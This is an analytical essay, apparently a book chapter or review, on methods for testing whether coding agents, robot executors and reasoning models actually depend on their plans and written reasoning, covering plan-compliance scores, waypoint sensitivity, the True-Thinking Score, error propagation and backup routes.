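*The Default Trap* (2026) measured both task success and the path taken in the same runs, using agents that look up information with software tools. On retail tasks with a model called Luna, the supplied plan shifted the agent's first choice of information by 93.3 percentage points, but success changed little, from 80.0% without a plan to 77.8% with one plan and 75.6% with another. In a group that used Gemini, the plan shifted the first choice less, by 33.3 points, but success fell more, from 100% without a plan to 86.1% and 80.6% with the two plans.

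The path is harder to score than success, though. A coding benchmark can be scored by running its tests, but someone has to decide whether a series of actions matches a plan. Oota and colleagues had two people judge whether agents had kept to their plans in 100 simulated household tasks. Their agreement was 0.35, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. A rule-based program agreed with them about as well as they agreed with each other, at 0.31 and 0.34.

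### Eight plans for a coding agent

In *From Plan to Action*, Liu and colleagues avoided some of this difficulty by scoring only broad phases of work. They analysed 21,120 runs of SWE-agent, a program that lets a language model work on a software repository. Most of the tasks came from SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real GitHub issues. The four models were GPT-5 mini, DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-R1 and the coding model Devstral-small.

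SWE-agent's standard plan has four phases. The agent navigates the code to find the fault, reproduces the bug by writing a test that fails, patches the code, and validates the patch with more tests. The researchers compared this plan with seven alternatives:

- no plan
- the plan without reproduction
- the plan without validation
- the plan with the repository's existing tests (regression tests) added near the beginning and at the end
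- the plan with a summary of the changes added at the end
- the plan with patching moved before reproduction
- the standard plan, repeated every five steps.

Software turned each run into a sequence of phases and gave the run three scores between 0 and 1. Phase compliance is the share of the plan's phases that appear at least once. Order compliance is the size of the largest set of phases whose first appearances follow the planned order, divided by the number of phases in the plan. Phase fidelity is the number of phases in the plan divided by the number of different phases in the plan and the run combined, so it falls when the agent does kinds of work that the plan doesn't mention. The overall score is the cube root of the product of the three.

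In one of the paper's examples, the agent reproduced the bug before it navigated the code, then patched and validated. It completed all four phases, so its phase compliance was 1, but only three were in the right order, so its order compliance was 3/4. If it did nothing outside the plan, its overall score was about 0.91. In another run, the agent went straight from navigation to patching and then stopped. Its phase compliance and order compliance were both 1/2, which gives an overall score of about 0.63 on the same assumption.

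These scores don't depend on what caused the match, so an agent that went through the four phases by habit would score 1 even if it never saw the plan.

### Compliance without dependence, and the reverse

Removing the whole plan lowered every model's success rate, but by very different amounts:

| Model | Success with the standard plan | Compliance, solved / unsolved issues | Usual phases with no plan | Loss of success with no plan |
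|---|---|---|---|---|
| Devstral-small | 64.8% | 0.92 / 0.90 | Most of the standard sequence | Small |
| GPT-5 mini | 56.3% | 0.75 / 0.77 | Part of the sequence, often without reproduction | Small |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 38.4% | 0.83 / 0.81 | Navigation and patching | Substantial |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 39.4% | 0.76 / 0.72 | Navigation and patching | Largest |

Devstral-small followed the plan more closely than any other model, but removing the plan reduced its task success only a little, because it went through most of the same phases anyway. DeepSeek-R1 followed the plan least closely, and its task success fell the most without it. Liu and colleagues suggest that a plan can focus an agent's reasoning even if the agent doesn't carry out all the phases.

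Compliance doesn't predict dependence, as GPT-5 mini shows even more clearly. Its compliance, averaged over solved and unsolved issues, was about 0.76, almost the same as DeepSeek-R1's 0.74, but its task success fell far less when the plan was removed. Oota and colleagues found a similar mismatch when they gave plans to agents that chose one action at a time. On a web benchmark, DeepSeek-V4 kept to the structure of its plans in 67.9% of runs, but having a plan raised its success by only 1.7 points. On the household tasks, it kept to the structure in 27.4% of runs, and having a plan raised its success by 4 points.

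Comparing solved with unsolved runs can't show whether compliance helps either, because the difficulty of an issue can affect both compliance and success. Compliance was significantly higher on solved issues for Devstral-small and DeepSeek-R1. The difference was well within chance for DeepSeek-V3, and compliance was slightly lower on solved issues for GPT-5 mini. GPT-5 mini often skipped reproduction on easy issues, where the description already pointed to the fault, and followed the plan more closely on hard ones. Its average compliance was 0.75 on the easy issues it solved and 0.83 on the hard ones.

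Devstral-small's success and sequence of phases changed little without a plan. But the plan matched what the model usually does, so to find out whether it was following the plan, the researcher has to ask for something it wouldn't otherwise do.

### When the plan conflicts with habit

A plan that puts patching before reproduction conflicts with Devstral-small's habit of reproducing the bug first. The agent mostly kept to its habit. Its order compliance on solved issues fell from 0.99 to 0.75, which is exactly what an agent would score if it always went through the four phases in the old order. Its success rate still fell moderately. Either the fall was due to chance, or the new plan affected something that a record of four phases doesn't capture, such as how thoroughly the agent tested its patch.

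DeepSeek-V3 responded in the opposite way. With the standard plan it often began by reproducing the bug, but with the reordered plan it often went directly from navigation to patching, as instructed. It solved 191 issues with the standard plan and 196 with the reordered one. On the issues where its results with the standard plan were stable, its success rate went from 38.3% to 38% after the change. Someone looking only at these success rates would have had no reason to think the plan's order mattered to this agent.

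Adding regression testing to the plan also affected the two models' paths differently. GPT-5 mini ran the existing tests first, as the plan required, while Devstral-small ran them after navigating. Both models' success rates fell only slightly.

When the plan left out reproducing the bug, GPT-5 mini and Devstral-small often did it anyway, but less consistently than when they had no plan. The incomplete plan therefore partly suppressed this step. Both models also solved noticeably fewer issues.

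GPT-5 mini's task success fell only a little when the researchers removed the entire plan, but it fell a great deal when they removed only the validation phase. An agent that ignored its plans would have been unaffected by the missing phase. GPT-5 mini seems to have followed the shortened plan and submitted patches that it would otherwise have tested and corrected. When it had no plan at all, it could fall back on its own way of working. The small effect of removing the whole plan therefore came at least partly from this backup route, and doesn't by itself show that the model hardly used the plan.

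Liu and colleagues conclude that, in general, an incomplete plan hurts performance more than having no plan. That fits GPT-5 mini, but DeepSeek-V3 seems to be an exception, because its performance fell only slightly when the plan omitted validation and substantially when it had no plan. DeepSeek-V3 tends to skip validation on its own, so omitting that phase from the plan made little difference.

Compliance scores are hard to compare across plans because changing the plan also changes the standard for judging a run. An agent that goes through all four phases and also runs regression tests has a fidelity of 4/5 under the standard plan. If the researcher deletes reproduction from the plan and the agent does exactly the same work, its fidelity falls to 3/5. A fall in compliance can therefore mean that the agent ignored the change. Comparing how often the agent reproduced the bug under each plan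 is a better way to tell whether the plan affected the path.

Success can also improve with little change in compliance. Repeating the standard plan every five steps raised all four models' success rates, but the compliance scores of GPT-5 mini and Devstral-small hardly changed.

### Issues solved only without the plan

Each model also solved some issues without a plan that it had failed to solve with the standard one. The researchers then ran the standard plan three times to see how many of these differences were due to chance:

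| Model | Solved only without a plan | Number remaining after the check on repeated runs | Issues with the same result in all three standard runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 23 | 4 | 323 of 500 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 11 | 7 | 287 of 500 |
| Devstral-small | 28 | 16 | 308 of 500 |
| GPT-5 mini | 34 | 4 | 401 of 500 |

The check reduced the total from 96 to 31. It also showed that individual results are unstable, since between a fifth and two-fifths of the issues changed from solved to unsolved or back even with an identical plan.

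Even the remaining 31 cases may include some that happened by chance. If an agent solves an issue a quarter of the time whether or not it has a plan, the chance that it fails three times with the plan and then succeeds in a single run without it is 0.75 × 0.75 × 0.75 × 0.25, or about 10.5%. A model with 75 such issues would produce about eight of these cases by chance, which is roughly the average in the table.

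The researchers also used a McNemar test to compare the three standard runs, found statistically significant differences, and took this as confirmation that the agents behave randomly. The test compares the number of issues that changed from solved to unsolved with the number that changed the other way, and chance alone should keep these numbers about equal. A significant difference therefore suggests that something else changed between the runs, which could also have affected the comparisons between plans.

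Still, the team read through the issues the agent solved only without a plan and found a consistent explanation. The standard plan told the agent to reproduce the bug first, which is often hard. The agent wrote a faulty test, then kept changing its patch to satisfy that test and never succeeded. Without the plan, it skipped the test and wrote a correct patch, possibly because it had seen the fix in training.

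If this explanation is right, the plan caused the agent to take a different path and fail. Such cases violate monotonicity, the assumption that a plan never turns a success into a failure. They are also fairly good evidence that the agent was following the plan, because it did what the plan required instead of taking a route that would have worked.

### How much of DeepSeek-R1's loss was about planning?

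A formatting problem affected DeepSeek-R1's results. To open a file or run a test, the model has to write its request in a fixed format, but in many runs it wrote the request as ordinary text. The software couldn't carry out these requests and ended the runs after repeated errors.

This happened on 349 of the 500 issues when the plan left out reproduction. If all of these runs failed and R1 solved the other 151 issues at its usual rate of 39.4%, it would have solved about 12% of all 500. That drop of about 27 points would then be no evidence of how well R1 can fix bugs without being told to reproduce them.

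Liu and colleagues infer that removing reproduction destabilised the way R1 interacted with the software. But the same fault occurred on 413 issues when they kept all four phases and only added a request for a summary at the end. By the same calculation, that would lower success to about 7%. The request removes no guidance about fixing bugs, so R1 was apparently sensitive to the prompt's wording or layout rather than to the loss of a particular phase.

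The fault also makes R1's compliance scores misleading. Without validation, the plan had three phases, and R1's phase compliance on unsolved issues was 0.20, an average of 0.6 phases per run. Many runs must therefore have ended before the agent had navigated the code, so the low score reflects broken runs more than a decision to work differently. R1's compliance on unsolved issues also fell from 0.72 to 0.42 when the software kept repeating the standard plan, although its success rate reportedly rose.

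The claim that R1 depends heavily on its plan is based on the runs with no plan, but the paper doesn't report how many requests were malformed in those runs. Two things suggest that the dependence is at least partly real. R1 usually got as far as patching, which it couldn't have done if most of its requests had failed from the start. DeepSeek-V3 also reduced its work to navigation and patching, and its success also fell substantially, though the paper doesn't report the same fault for it. But R1's larger loss could still be due to formatting errors. A researcher could check this by having the software accept requests written as plain text and running the tests again.

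All of these results come from issues that may have been in the models' training data. The researchers repeated the study on SWE-bench Pro, whose issues are harder and less likely to have been in that data, and compliance was 13% lower on average. They kept only the 31 issues that at least one model could solve with the standard plan, which is too few to measure small effects on success.

### Waypoints that made no difference

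Robots allow a finer measure of the path because their actions are numbers. Xie, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Fast Plans, Faithful Actions*, studied a system in which a large model takes camera images and an instruction and writes a plan of up to seven waypoints. Each waypoint has a target position for the arm, a command to open or close the gripper, and a duration. A smaller network, the executor, turns each waypoint into a series of movements. It also receives information from the images and the instruction, so it could work out what to do without the waypoint.

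The planner was slow. On a real two-armed robot, the arms spent 71% of the time waiting, mostly for the next plan. The team therefore had a practical reason to find out whether the executor was using the plans.

Their first measure, sensitivity (*S*), compares the change in the executor's movement caused by a different waypoint with the change caused by different random noise. The executor refines this noise into a movement, so its movements vary slightly even with the same input. The researchers first changed the waypoint while holding the noise, images, instruction and starting position fixed. They then restored the waypoint and changed only the noise.

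*S* = (median change in movement from a new waypoint) / (median change in movement from new noise)

An *S* of 100% means that changing the waypoint has as much effect as drawing new noise. This gives researchers a standard for what counts as a small change, which Lewis's account of causation as influence lacks.

The second measure, utility (*U*), is the success rate with the original plan minus the success rate with the targets erased. To erase a target, the researchers set it to the arm's position at the start of that movement, leaving the gripper commands and durations unchanged. They measured *U* over 500 attempts at the long tasks in LIBERO, a set of simulated robot tasks, and *S* on 64 separate movements.

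| Version of the executor | *S* for the target | *S* for the duration | Response to a new camera image, relative to the baseline | Success with the full plan | *U* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.6% | 19% | 100% | 91.0% | 0.0 points |
| Naive injection | 348% | 106% | 27% | 15% | 14 points |
| Final method | 42.6% | 26.4% | 82% | 96.2% | 7.4 points |

In the baseline, erasing the target had almost no effect on the movements and none on the success rate. The executor did respond to other inputs. A different camera image changed its movements by 281% of the noise level, and a different instruction changed them by 158%.

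Xie and colleagues attribute this to training. The executor learned from demonstrations in which each situation had only one target, so it could learn the right movement from the images and the instruction. Training did not reward it for also reading the target.

### More sensitivity isn't always better

The team first tried to fix this by feeding the displacement to the target (its distance and direction) into every layer of the executor, an approach they call naive injection. Sensitivity rose to 348%, but success fell to 15%. In the demonstrations, this displacement is roughly the sum of the movements the executor has to produce, so the executor could do well in training by dividing it into steps without using the images. When performing a task, it then made too little use of the camera to correct itself, and every failed attempt ran out of time.

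This version used the slower of two planners, and the other two versions in the table used the faster one. The slower planner can't explain the collapse, because the baseline executor achieved 92.2% with it.

The final method keeps the extra route for the target but limits it in three ways. The target affects only the early stages of refining a movement, when the executor sets the movement's rough direction. During training, the researchers added noise to the target, so the executor had to check it against the images. They also hid the target in 15% of the training examples so that the executor could still act without one.

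That last step trains a backup route by design. With the targets erased, the final version still succeeded in 96.2 − 7.4 = 88.8% of attempts. Under the Tian–Pearl bounds, the PN of having the original targets rather than the erased ones is at least 7.4/96.2, or about 0.08. For naive injection it is at least 14/15, or about 0.93. Judged by necessity alone, naive injection would look much better at using plans than the final version, even though it usually failed and the final version nearly always succeeded.

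*S* is also a limited measure of following because it records how much the movements changed, but not whether they changed in the right direction. An executor that moved away from each new target could have a high *S*. A more direct test would record whether the arm ended nearer to the altered target. *The Default Trap* comes closer to this by recording which piece of information the agent chose first.

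The noise level also differs between versions, which affects comparisons of *S*. Naive injection has 8.2 times the sensitivity of the final method, but it also varies less from one random draw to the next. In absolute terms, its movements changed 5.8 times as much. The baseline's change was tiny by either measure.

### Why two nulls are stronger than one

The baseline gave a null result on success and very nearly one on actions. Together these rule out more than the first alone. The table shows what removing or spoiling a plan would do on an easy task, if the plan and the executor's own solution call for different actions:

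| Executor | Does success change? | Do the actions change? |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores the plan | No | No |
| Tries its own solution first | No | No |
| Follows the plan, with a backup | No | Yes |
| Runs plan and own solution in parallel | No | Yes |
| Follows the plan, no backup | Yes | Yes |

Researchers can identify the follower with a backup and the parallel executor by recording actions as well as task success, because each does something different once the plan is gone.

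This depends on the plan and the backup leading to different actions, which is why Devstral-small's near-null result on both outcomes was much less informative. In the robot test, the erased target conflicted with the task. An executor following its targets should have tried to stay where it was, at least at first, but the baseline moved almost exactly as before.

Each measure can also detect some effects that the other would miss. *S* is a median, so it could be close to zero even if the target mattered in nearly half of the 64 movements. If those movements were important, however, erasing every target should have caused some attempts to fail. *U* would miss a change of path that the executor later corrected, but *S* would probably detect it because it compares movements before any correction.

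An executor that tries its own solution first would show both null results on easy tasks, but erasing the targets should lower its success rate on hard ones. The baseline failed 9% of the time with the full plan and no more often without the targets, so there is no sign that it relied on the targets for difficult attempts. A small effect is still possible, because the margin of error on *U* is about ±3.5 points if we treat the two sets of 500 attempts as independent.

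The executor may also have detected that the erased targets were implausible and substituted its own. It would have had to infer nearly the same target from the images to produce such similar movements. A plausible but wrong target, such as the position of a different object on the table, would test this better because the executor would be less likely to reject it.

Other parts of the plan could still affect the executor, despite the two null results. Lengthening a waypoint's duration by four control steps changed the baseline's movements by 19% of the noise level, about 30 times the effect of erasing the target. The duration also determines how many of the executor's movements the software carries out before going on to the next waypoint, so it would have affected the robot even if the network's output had not depended on it. The erasure test left the gripper commands in place. Correcting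 a target in this plan would have had almost no influence on where the arm went, but correcting a duration could have changed how the arm moved and when it went on to the next waypoint.

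## Tests that remove the backup route

On an easy task, an executor with a reliable solution of its own succeeds with or without a plan, so perturbing the plan reveals little. A researcher can learn more from the same task by also disabling that solution. She runs the executor with an intact plan and with a perturbed one, first with its backup available and then with the backup disabled, which gives four results instead of two. ("Backup" here covers any solution of the executor's own, even one that it tries first.)

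| Executor, on an easy task | Intact plan, backup available | Perturbed plan, backup available | Intact plan, backup disabled | Perturbed plan, backup disabled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores the plan | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Follows it, with a backup | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Runs plan and own solution in parallel | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Tries its own solution first | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Follows it, no backup | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

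When the backup is available, this is the ordinary perturbation test, and only the executor that follows the plan and has no backup responds to the change. Once the backup is disabled, success depends on the plan for every executor except the one that ignores it.

The last column shows whether the disabling worked, because no executor should succeed there. Even partial disabling helps. Suppose an executor normally solves 90% of tasks without a plan, but only 20% after the researcher partly disables its backup route. Perturbing the plan then lowers the success rate of a follower with a backup by 80 points instead of 10, while the success rate of an executor that ignores its plan still doesn't change.

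If the executor fails when the plan is intact and the backup is disabled, the result is harder to interpret. The executor may never use plans, or the researcher may have removed something it needs to carry one out. For example, preventing a coding agent from reading the repository stops it from diagnosing the fault itself, but also stops it from making the planned edit. To check for this, the researcher could write a simple script that carries out the planned steps exactly and see whether it succeeds with the backup disabled.

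### Four ways to disable a backup

The simplest way to remove the backup route is to choose tasks that the executor fails without a plan. Researchers should first run each task several times without one, because an executor that solves a task half the time will fail a single trial half the time, and the test would then include a task it can sometimes solve without a plan. Results from these tasks may not carry over to easy ones. In Liu and colleagues' tests of coding agents, GPT-5 mini followed its plan more closely on hard issues than on easy ones.

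A researcher can instead put necessary information only in the plan. If the task is to restore a customer's account and the account number appears only in the plan, an executor that ignores the plan can succeed only by guessing. But an executor could take the number from the plan and work out everything else itself, so its success would be little evidence that it followed the plan's other steps. Withholding the whole task statement, as in the design from mediation analysis, is an extreme version of this method.

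Another option is to corrupt the other sources of the answer, for example by planting an error in the documentation that the executor would use to find its own solution. But a corrupted source can also push the executor towards a particular wrong action, as contrary rationales did in *Agentic Critical Training*. An executor that normally uses its plan might then fail because it gives the documentation more weight when the two conflict.

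Finally, the researcher can block recovery after the perturbation by limiting the number of actions, stopping the executor from rerunning tests, or demanding an immediate answer. This also interferes with ordinary work, since an executor with a good plan may need a second attempt after a typing error.

### The True-Thinking Score

In *Can Aha Moments be Fake?*, Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025) applied a crossed design to single steps in a chain of thought. They corrupted the surrounding text and had the model answer immediately. In a post about the work, they explain that a step can matter in two ways. In an AND arrangement, the model needs both the step and the text before it. In an OR arrangement, either is enough, as when a step checks a result the model has already reached. Changing an OR step while leaving the earlier text intact may have no effect, even if the model uses the step.

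The procedure for each step is:

1. Let the model write its whole chain and record its final answer.
2. Cut the chain immediately after the step, add the words "The final result is", and record the probability that the model gives to its original answer.
3. Raise or lower each number in the step by 1, 2 or 3 and record the probability again. If the step has no numbers, delete it. The change in probability is the step's effect in an intact context, which the researchers call necessity.
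4. Change the numbers in all the earlier steps and repeat both measurements. The difference is the step's effect in a corrupted context, which they call sufficiency.
5. Average the sizes of the two effects, ignoring whether each is positive or negative.

The result is the True-Thinking Score, or TTS:

TTS = ½ (|effect in intact context| + |effect in corrupted context|).

Most scores were very low. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen-2.5 model, which DeepSeek had trained on reasoning from its R1 model, had a mean score near 0.03 on AIME problems. Only 6.4% of its steps scored above 0.3, and 2.3% scored above 0.7. On MATH, another set of competition problems, the share of steps scoring 0.005 or less was nearly 60% for Qwen3.6-35B, about 35% for Kimi-K2.6 and nearly 30% for Nemotron3-Super-120B.

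Zhao and colleagues call such steps decorative. They show that deleting the lowest-scoring half of Nemotron's steps left its accuracy mostly intact, while deleting high-scoring steps quickly reduced it. This is evidence that the model can do without the low-scoring steps even as a group, but it doesn't show that the model didn't use them when they were there.

A step might also score low because the question stays in the model's context. If the model can answer directly from the question, neither the step nor the earlier text will seem to matter, even if the model normally gets its answer from them. This is unlikely for a 7-billion-parameter model on AIME but more plausible for a much larger one on MATH.

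The other reason is that the chain stops right after the step, so an early step cannot affect the later ones. Suppose the chain begins "Tickets cost £8 each" and the model has to answer at once. If it can't do the whole sum without writing out more steps, it will give little probability to the right total whether the price is £8 or £9. The step will then score near zero, although the rest of the calculation depends on it. In a long solution, most steps come well before the model could give an answer. This could also explain why later steps scored higher on average.

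### What the average hides

Averaging the two effects gives the same score to steps with opposite roles:

| Role of the step | Effect in intact context | Effect in corrupted context | TTS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Needed together with the context (AND) | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Either the step or the context is enough (OR) | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Determines the answer by itself | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Has no effect | 0 | 0 | 0 |

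If we applied the score to whole plans, with the executor's own solution as the context, the follower with a backup would score 0.5 on an easy task. So would an executor that needs both the task statement and the plan. An overseer would want to tell the two apart, because an error in the plan would make only the second fail.

This problem occurs in practice, since Zhao and colleagues found many steps whose two effects were very different. An average score of 0.3 could mean 0.6 in one test and 0 in the other, or 0.3 in both. Scores above 0.7 are less ambiguous because neither effect can exceed 1, so both must be above 0.4.

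To defend the average, the researchers calculated the difference in a model's internal activity between high-scoring and low-scoring steps, then added or subtracted it to make the model use or disregard a particular step. On MATH, the difference based on the full score flipped 38.0% of answers in one test and 62.5% in another. A version based only on the effect in an intact context flipped 10.0% and 41.6%. So the corrupted-context test adds information, but reporting the two effects separately would preserve it too.

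Ignoring the sign also means that a step that makes the final answer less likely counts as much as one that supports it. With the sign ignored, chance alone would produce a positive score if a researcher used success rates from repeated runs instead of probabilities. With 50 runs in each cell and a true success rate of 50% throughout, an executor that ignored its plan would score about 0.08 on average.

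### When the test triggers the backup

Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, also altered a step and cut the chain after it, but they let the model continue writing from there. The model could then carry the error into later steps or recover from it. They used only problems the model had already solved, and sorted the continuations into three groups. In error propagation, the model followed the altered step to a wrong answer. In self-correction, it detected the error and repaired it. In silent bypass, it carried on with the right values without mentioning the error.

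A test that plants an error in one of the model's steps can itself trigger a backup, self-correction. The original run had no planted error to correct, so the model's recovery doesn't show whether it had been relying on the step. Similarly, a driver who has been following her navigation device will ignore it if it directs her into a lake.

Self-correction and silent bypass are hard to tell apart from the text alone. When a model writes "3" after the researcher has changed a 3 to a 7, it may have detected the error or never used the altered number. Jia and Mu gave a language model four sets of instructions for classifying 15,336 continuations that had avoided the error. The share it classified as silent bypass ranged from 4.0% to 89.2%. Error propagation was much easier to identify, and two human annotators agreed on it in all 500 cases they read.

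Error propagation generally rose with difficulty in two of the three models. Each cell below gives the model's ordinary accuracy, then the share of altered steps that led to a wrong answer:

| Model | School maths (GSM8K) | Exam questions (MMLU) | Hard reasoning (BIG-Bench Hard) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 86.5% / 3.9% | 74.8% / 22.3% | 57.9% / 40.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 55.3% / 12.4% | 40.8% / 62.8% | 40.1% / 65.5% |
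| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-7B | 38.5% / 5.1% | 52.4% / 2.7% | 20.2% / 16.8% |

Some of the hard-reasoning figure for Gemma is due to misclassification. In a random sample, the annotators found that 24% of errors on these tasks had propagated, compared with 44% under the paper's labels. They found 15% on the exam questions and none on school maths, so the task types ranked in the same order but the differences between them were smaller.

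### Does difficulty remove the backup?

The different datasets also received different kinds of alteration, so Jia and Mu ran a further comparison with Gemma. They either changed a number in a step or inserted a false statement, such as a confident claim that the answer was something else:

| Alteration | Easy arithmetic | Hard arithmetic |
|---|---|---|
| Changed number | 3.9% propagated | 64.5% propagated |
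| False statement | 6.5% propagated | 18.6% propagated |

An executor with a backup route would produce this pattern. Suppose the model uses its written steps equally on both sets of problems, but can redo an easy sum much more reliably than a hard one. Errors in those steps would then rarely spread on the easy set and often spread on the hard one. Jia and Mu conclude instead that the model ignores its own reasoning on easy tasks, but their test can't distinguish between these explanations.

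The hard-arithmetic result is more informative. Gemma had solved all of these problems before the alteration, so difficulty alone doesn't explain its failures. Across the main datasets, continuations that ended in error also repeated more of the altered text than those that bypassed it, which suggests that the model was adopting the error and not just losing track of the problem.

Jia and Mu attribute 98.8% of the variation that their statistical model explains to difficulty, and only 0.8% to the type of alteration. This covers 28,584 continuations, only 939 of which involved changed numbers in hard arithmetic. Within hard arithmetic, the type of alteration made a difference of 46 percentage points. Changing a number had much less effect on logic and counting problems. Making a task harder therefore isn't enough for an alteration to have a large effect, because the alteration also has to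 affect something the model needs.

Ordinary accuracy is also only an indirect measure of the backup. It includes attempts where the model reasoned in writing, but a backup has to work without the text being tested. A researcher could measure the backup more directly by asking the model to answer without written reasoning.

DeepSeek's results show that a backup may still work when the task is difficult. Its errors propagated much less often than the other models', even though its accuracy was usually lower. Jia and Mu suggest that it learned to check its work during training. But they altered only the steps it wrote after its private thinking section. If that section remained in the prompt, the model still had a second copy of the solution.

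This is the same DeepSeek-trained Qwen model that had a mean True-Thinking Score near 0.03 on AIME. Zhao and colleagues take that result as a sign that harder problems don't necessarily make reasoning more faithful, which seems to conflict with Jia and Mu's main finding. But the model was an exception in the later study too, which resolves some of the conflict.

The two methods also give higher scores to different parts of a chain. When the model must answer immediately, later steps score higher on average. When it can continue, earlier alterations have more effect. Errors introduced a quarter of the way through the chain propagated 33.5% of the time, compared with 22.5% for those introduced three-quarters of the way through. An early error has more steps to spread through, but an immediate answer prevents it from spreading. An experiment that blocks recovery this way therefore can't also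 measure a step's full effect.

### A tool that chose another region

A tool the executor uses can also cause a null result. In *Learning to Seek Evidence*, Huang, Lin and colleagues (2025) built an agent that diagnoses chest X-rays. It can call a tool that looks for evidence of a condition and returns a confidence score, sometimes with the supporting region of the image.

The researchers covered parts of the image to see whether the tool's score fell. Covering a region human experts had marked lowered the score by 0.133, compared with 0.084 for a random region. Covering the region the tool itself had chosen lowered it by 0.000. The researchers explain that the tool moved to the next most promising region and returned nearly the same score. The first region could therefore have determined the original score even though covering it made no difference.

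The explanation is plausible, but the figures leave some doubt. Covering the tool's own region changed the score by 0.000, and so did covering a random region. The tool's usual mode scores the whole image without choosing a region, so in many cases there may have been nothing to cover.

Huang and colleagues then tested the agent as a whole. They took 77 cases in which it had used the tool's evidence, covered the region in question and ran the diagnosis again. The agent's Brier score, the average squared gap between its stated probability and the truth, rose from 0.441 to 0.470, so covering the region made its predictions somewhat less accurate. The researchers call this result unequivocal, but they report no comparison with covering a random region in the same 77 cases. The cases also seem to come from a version of the agent whose evidence the paper describes as non-visual, because that version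 used the evidence in 38.5% of 200 cases, which is exactly 77. If so, it isn't clear what the covered region had contributed to the original diagnosis.

A researcher could block this kind of backup by forcing the tool to score the same region after covering it. Similarly, they could stop a planning agent from writing a new plan when a step fails.

### Backups inside networks

Researchers who study the insides of neural networks face the same problem when they ablate a component (disable it or replace its activity). *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) relates this work to the philosophy of causation and gives two examples of preemption, backup heads and the Hydra effect. Backup heads, which Kevin Wang and colleagues reported in 2023, are attention heads (components that move information between words) that take over when researchers ablate the heads that normally do a job.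 McGrath and colleagues described the Hydra effect, a similar kind of compensation, in the same year.

Mueller says that a simple ablation will find the main component, but won't find the backup unless the researcher has already ablated the main one. The claim about the main component doesn't fit the case of Suzy and Billy, in which Billy's throw would break the bottle even without Suzy's, as Mueller notes in the same passage. An ablation finds the main component only if the backup is imperfect or the researcher measures something other than the final output. For example, if a head normally adds 10 units to the right answer's score and its backup supplies 7 after the head is ablated, the score drops by 3, but if the backup supplies all 10, the score doesn't change.

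After ablating the main component, a researcher can ablate others one at a time to find out which has taken over. To test an executor the same way, she could perturb the plan and then separately remove the documentation, the tests and the option to retry. If the executor fails only when it loses the tests, it was probably using them to recover.

Symmetric overdetermination is harder to find because removing either cause alone leaves the effect in place. Mueller noted in 2024 that nobody had yet demonstrated it in a large language model. He thought that several components usually add to an effect, so removing one still causes a measurable drop. Dutta and colleagues reported something closer to the parallel executor that year. Jia and Mu write that Dutta's team found that models solve problems by shortcuts and by the written procedure at the same time, and that the two pathways meet in later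 layers. This is evidence of parallel processing, but it doesn't establish that either pathway would be enough alone.

### The cost of testing combinations

A researcher may have to remove causes in combination to find every redundant one. A plan with ten steps has 45 pairs of steps and 1,023 combinations of one or more steps. Testing every combination on 100 tasks, with ten runs of each, would take more than a million runs. The numbers are much larger inside a network, where 1,000 components form 499,500 pairs and about 166 million groups of three. Testing pairs isn't enough if there are three backups, because removing any two leaves the third.

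Mueller suggests a greedy search as a compromise. The researcher removes the component with the largest effect, then finds the one with the largest effect once the first is gone, and so on. This can work when backups are imperfect. But if two causes are each fully sufficient, removing either one alone has no effect, so the researcher has no reason to start with them.

He recommends activating normally inactive components as well as ablating active ones. For a plan, this corresponds to deleting each step in turn and then supplying each step alone, as *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* did with written reasoning. A ten-step plan needs only 20 such tests.

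Testing each step for both necessity and sufficiency can mislead even in a simple case. Suppose steps 1 and 2 together give the answer, and steps 3 and 4 together give it by another method. Removing any one step leaves the other pair intact, and no step is enough alone. All four steps would appear useless, although removing the whole plan could make the executor fail.

The True-Thinking Score has a version of this problem. It would detect step 2, because the chain stops before the second method begins, but steps 3 and 4 would each score zero. A passage in which a model checks its work often has several steps like these. Zhao and colleagues report that about 12% of such steps in the Qwen model, and 21% in Nemotron, scored below 0.005. They also tested whole passages of low-scoring checks. When they corrupted everything before such a passage, the model's right answers became wrong, even though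 the intact checks could have led it to the right ones. These low scores are therefore less likely to have come only from testing the steps separately.

Researchers can run fewer tests by grouping steps that serve the same purpose. For a coding plan, they might remove everything about finding the fault, then everything about testing the patch. But they would have to choose the groups in advance and could miss redundancy between groups.

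### What the executor did in the original run

The main objection to all of these tests also applied to withholding the task statement. The tests show that an executor can use a plan when it has no alternative, but not that it used the plan when an alternative was available. An executor that tries its own solution first would pass, even though it never uses the plan on easy tasks.

How serious this is depends on whether the backup was active in the original run. Halpern and Pearl's definition lets us hold a route fixed at its actual value. In the follower with a backup, the executor's own route was inactive, so disabling it should not change the run when the plan is intact. If the executor was using its own solution, disabling that route creates a different run.

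Recording the executor's actions can help distinguish these cases if its own solution calls for a different edit from the plan. The executor that follows the plan makes the planned edit whether or not its own solution is available. The executor that tries its own solution first makes the planned edit only after the researcher disables that solution. The parallel executor makes both edits until the researcher disables its own solution.

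If the plan and the executor's own solution call for the same edit, a researcher could look inside the model to find when the answer becomes available. Kudo, Aoki and colleagues (2026) did this with small arithmetic problems such as "A = 1 + B, B = 2 + 3; A = ?" in *LLMs Faithfully and Iteratively Compute Answers During CoT*. At each point in the problem and the written solution, they trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers that predict a value from the model's internal activity.

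Across nine models, the probes read the final answer to two-step problems correctly 18% to 26% of the time before the written solution began, and 93% to 100% of the time once it was under way. The models apparently hadn't worked out the answer in advance. The probes read the value of B, which takes only one addition, more often before the solution began, with accuracies of 29% to 67%.

A value can be readable from a model's internal activity without affecting its answer, so Kudo and colleagues also replaced parts of that activity with activity from a different problem. In Qwen2.5-7B, replacing activity in the relevant part of the written solution often made the model give the other problem's answer, while replacing it in the problem statement had little effect. They conclude that the answer depended on the written solution. The original problem remained available to the model throughout,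 so the result doesn't depend on disabling that other source of information.

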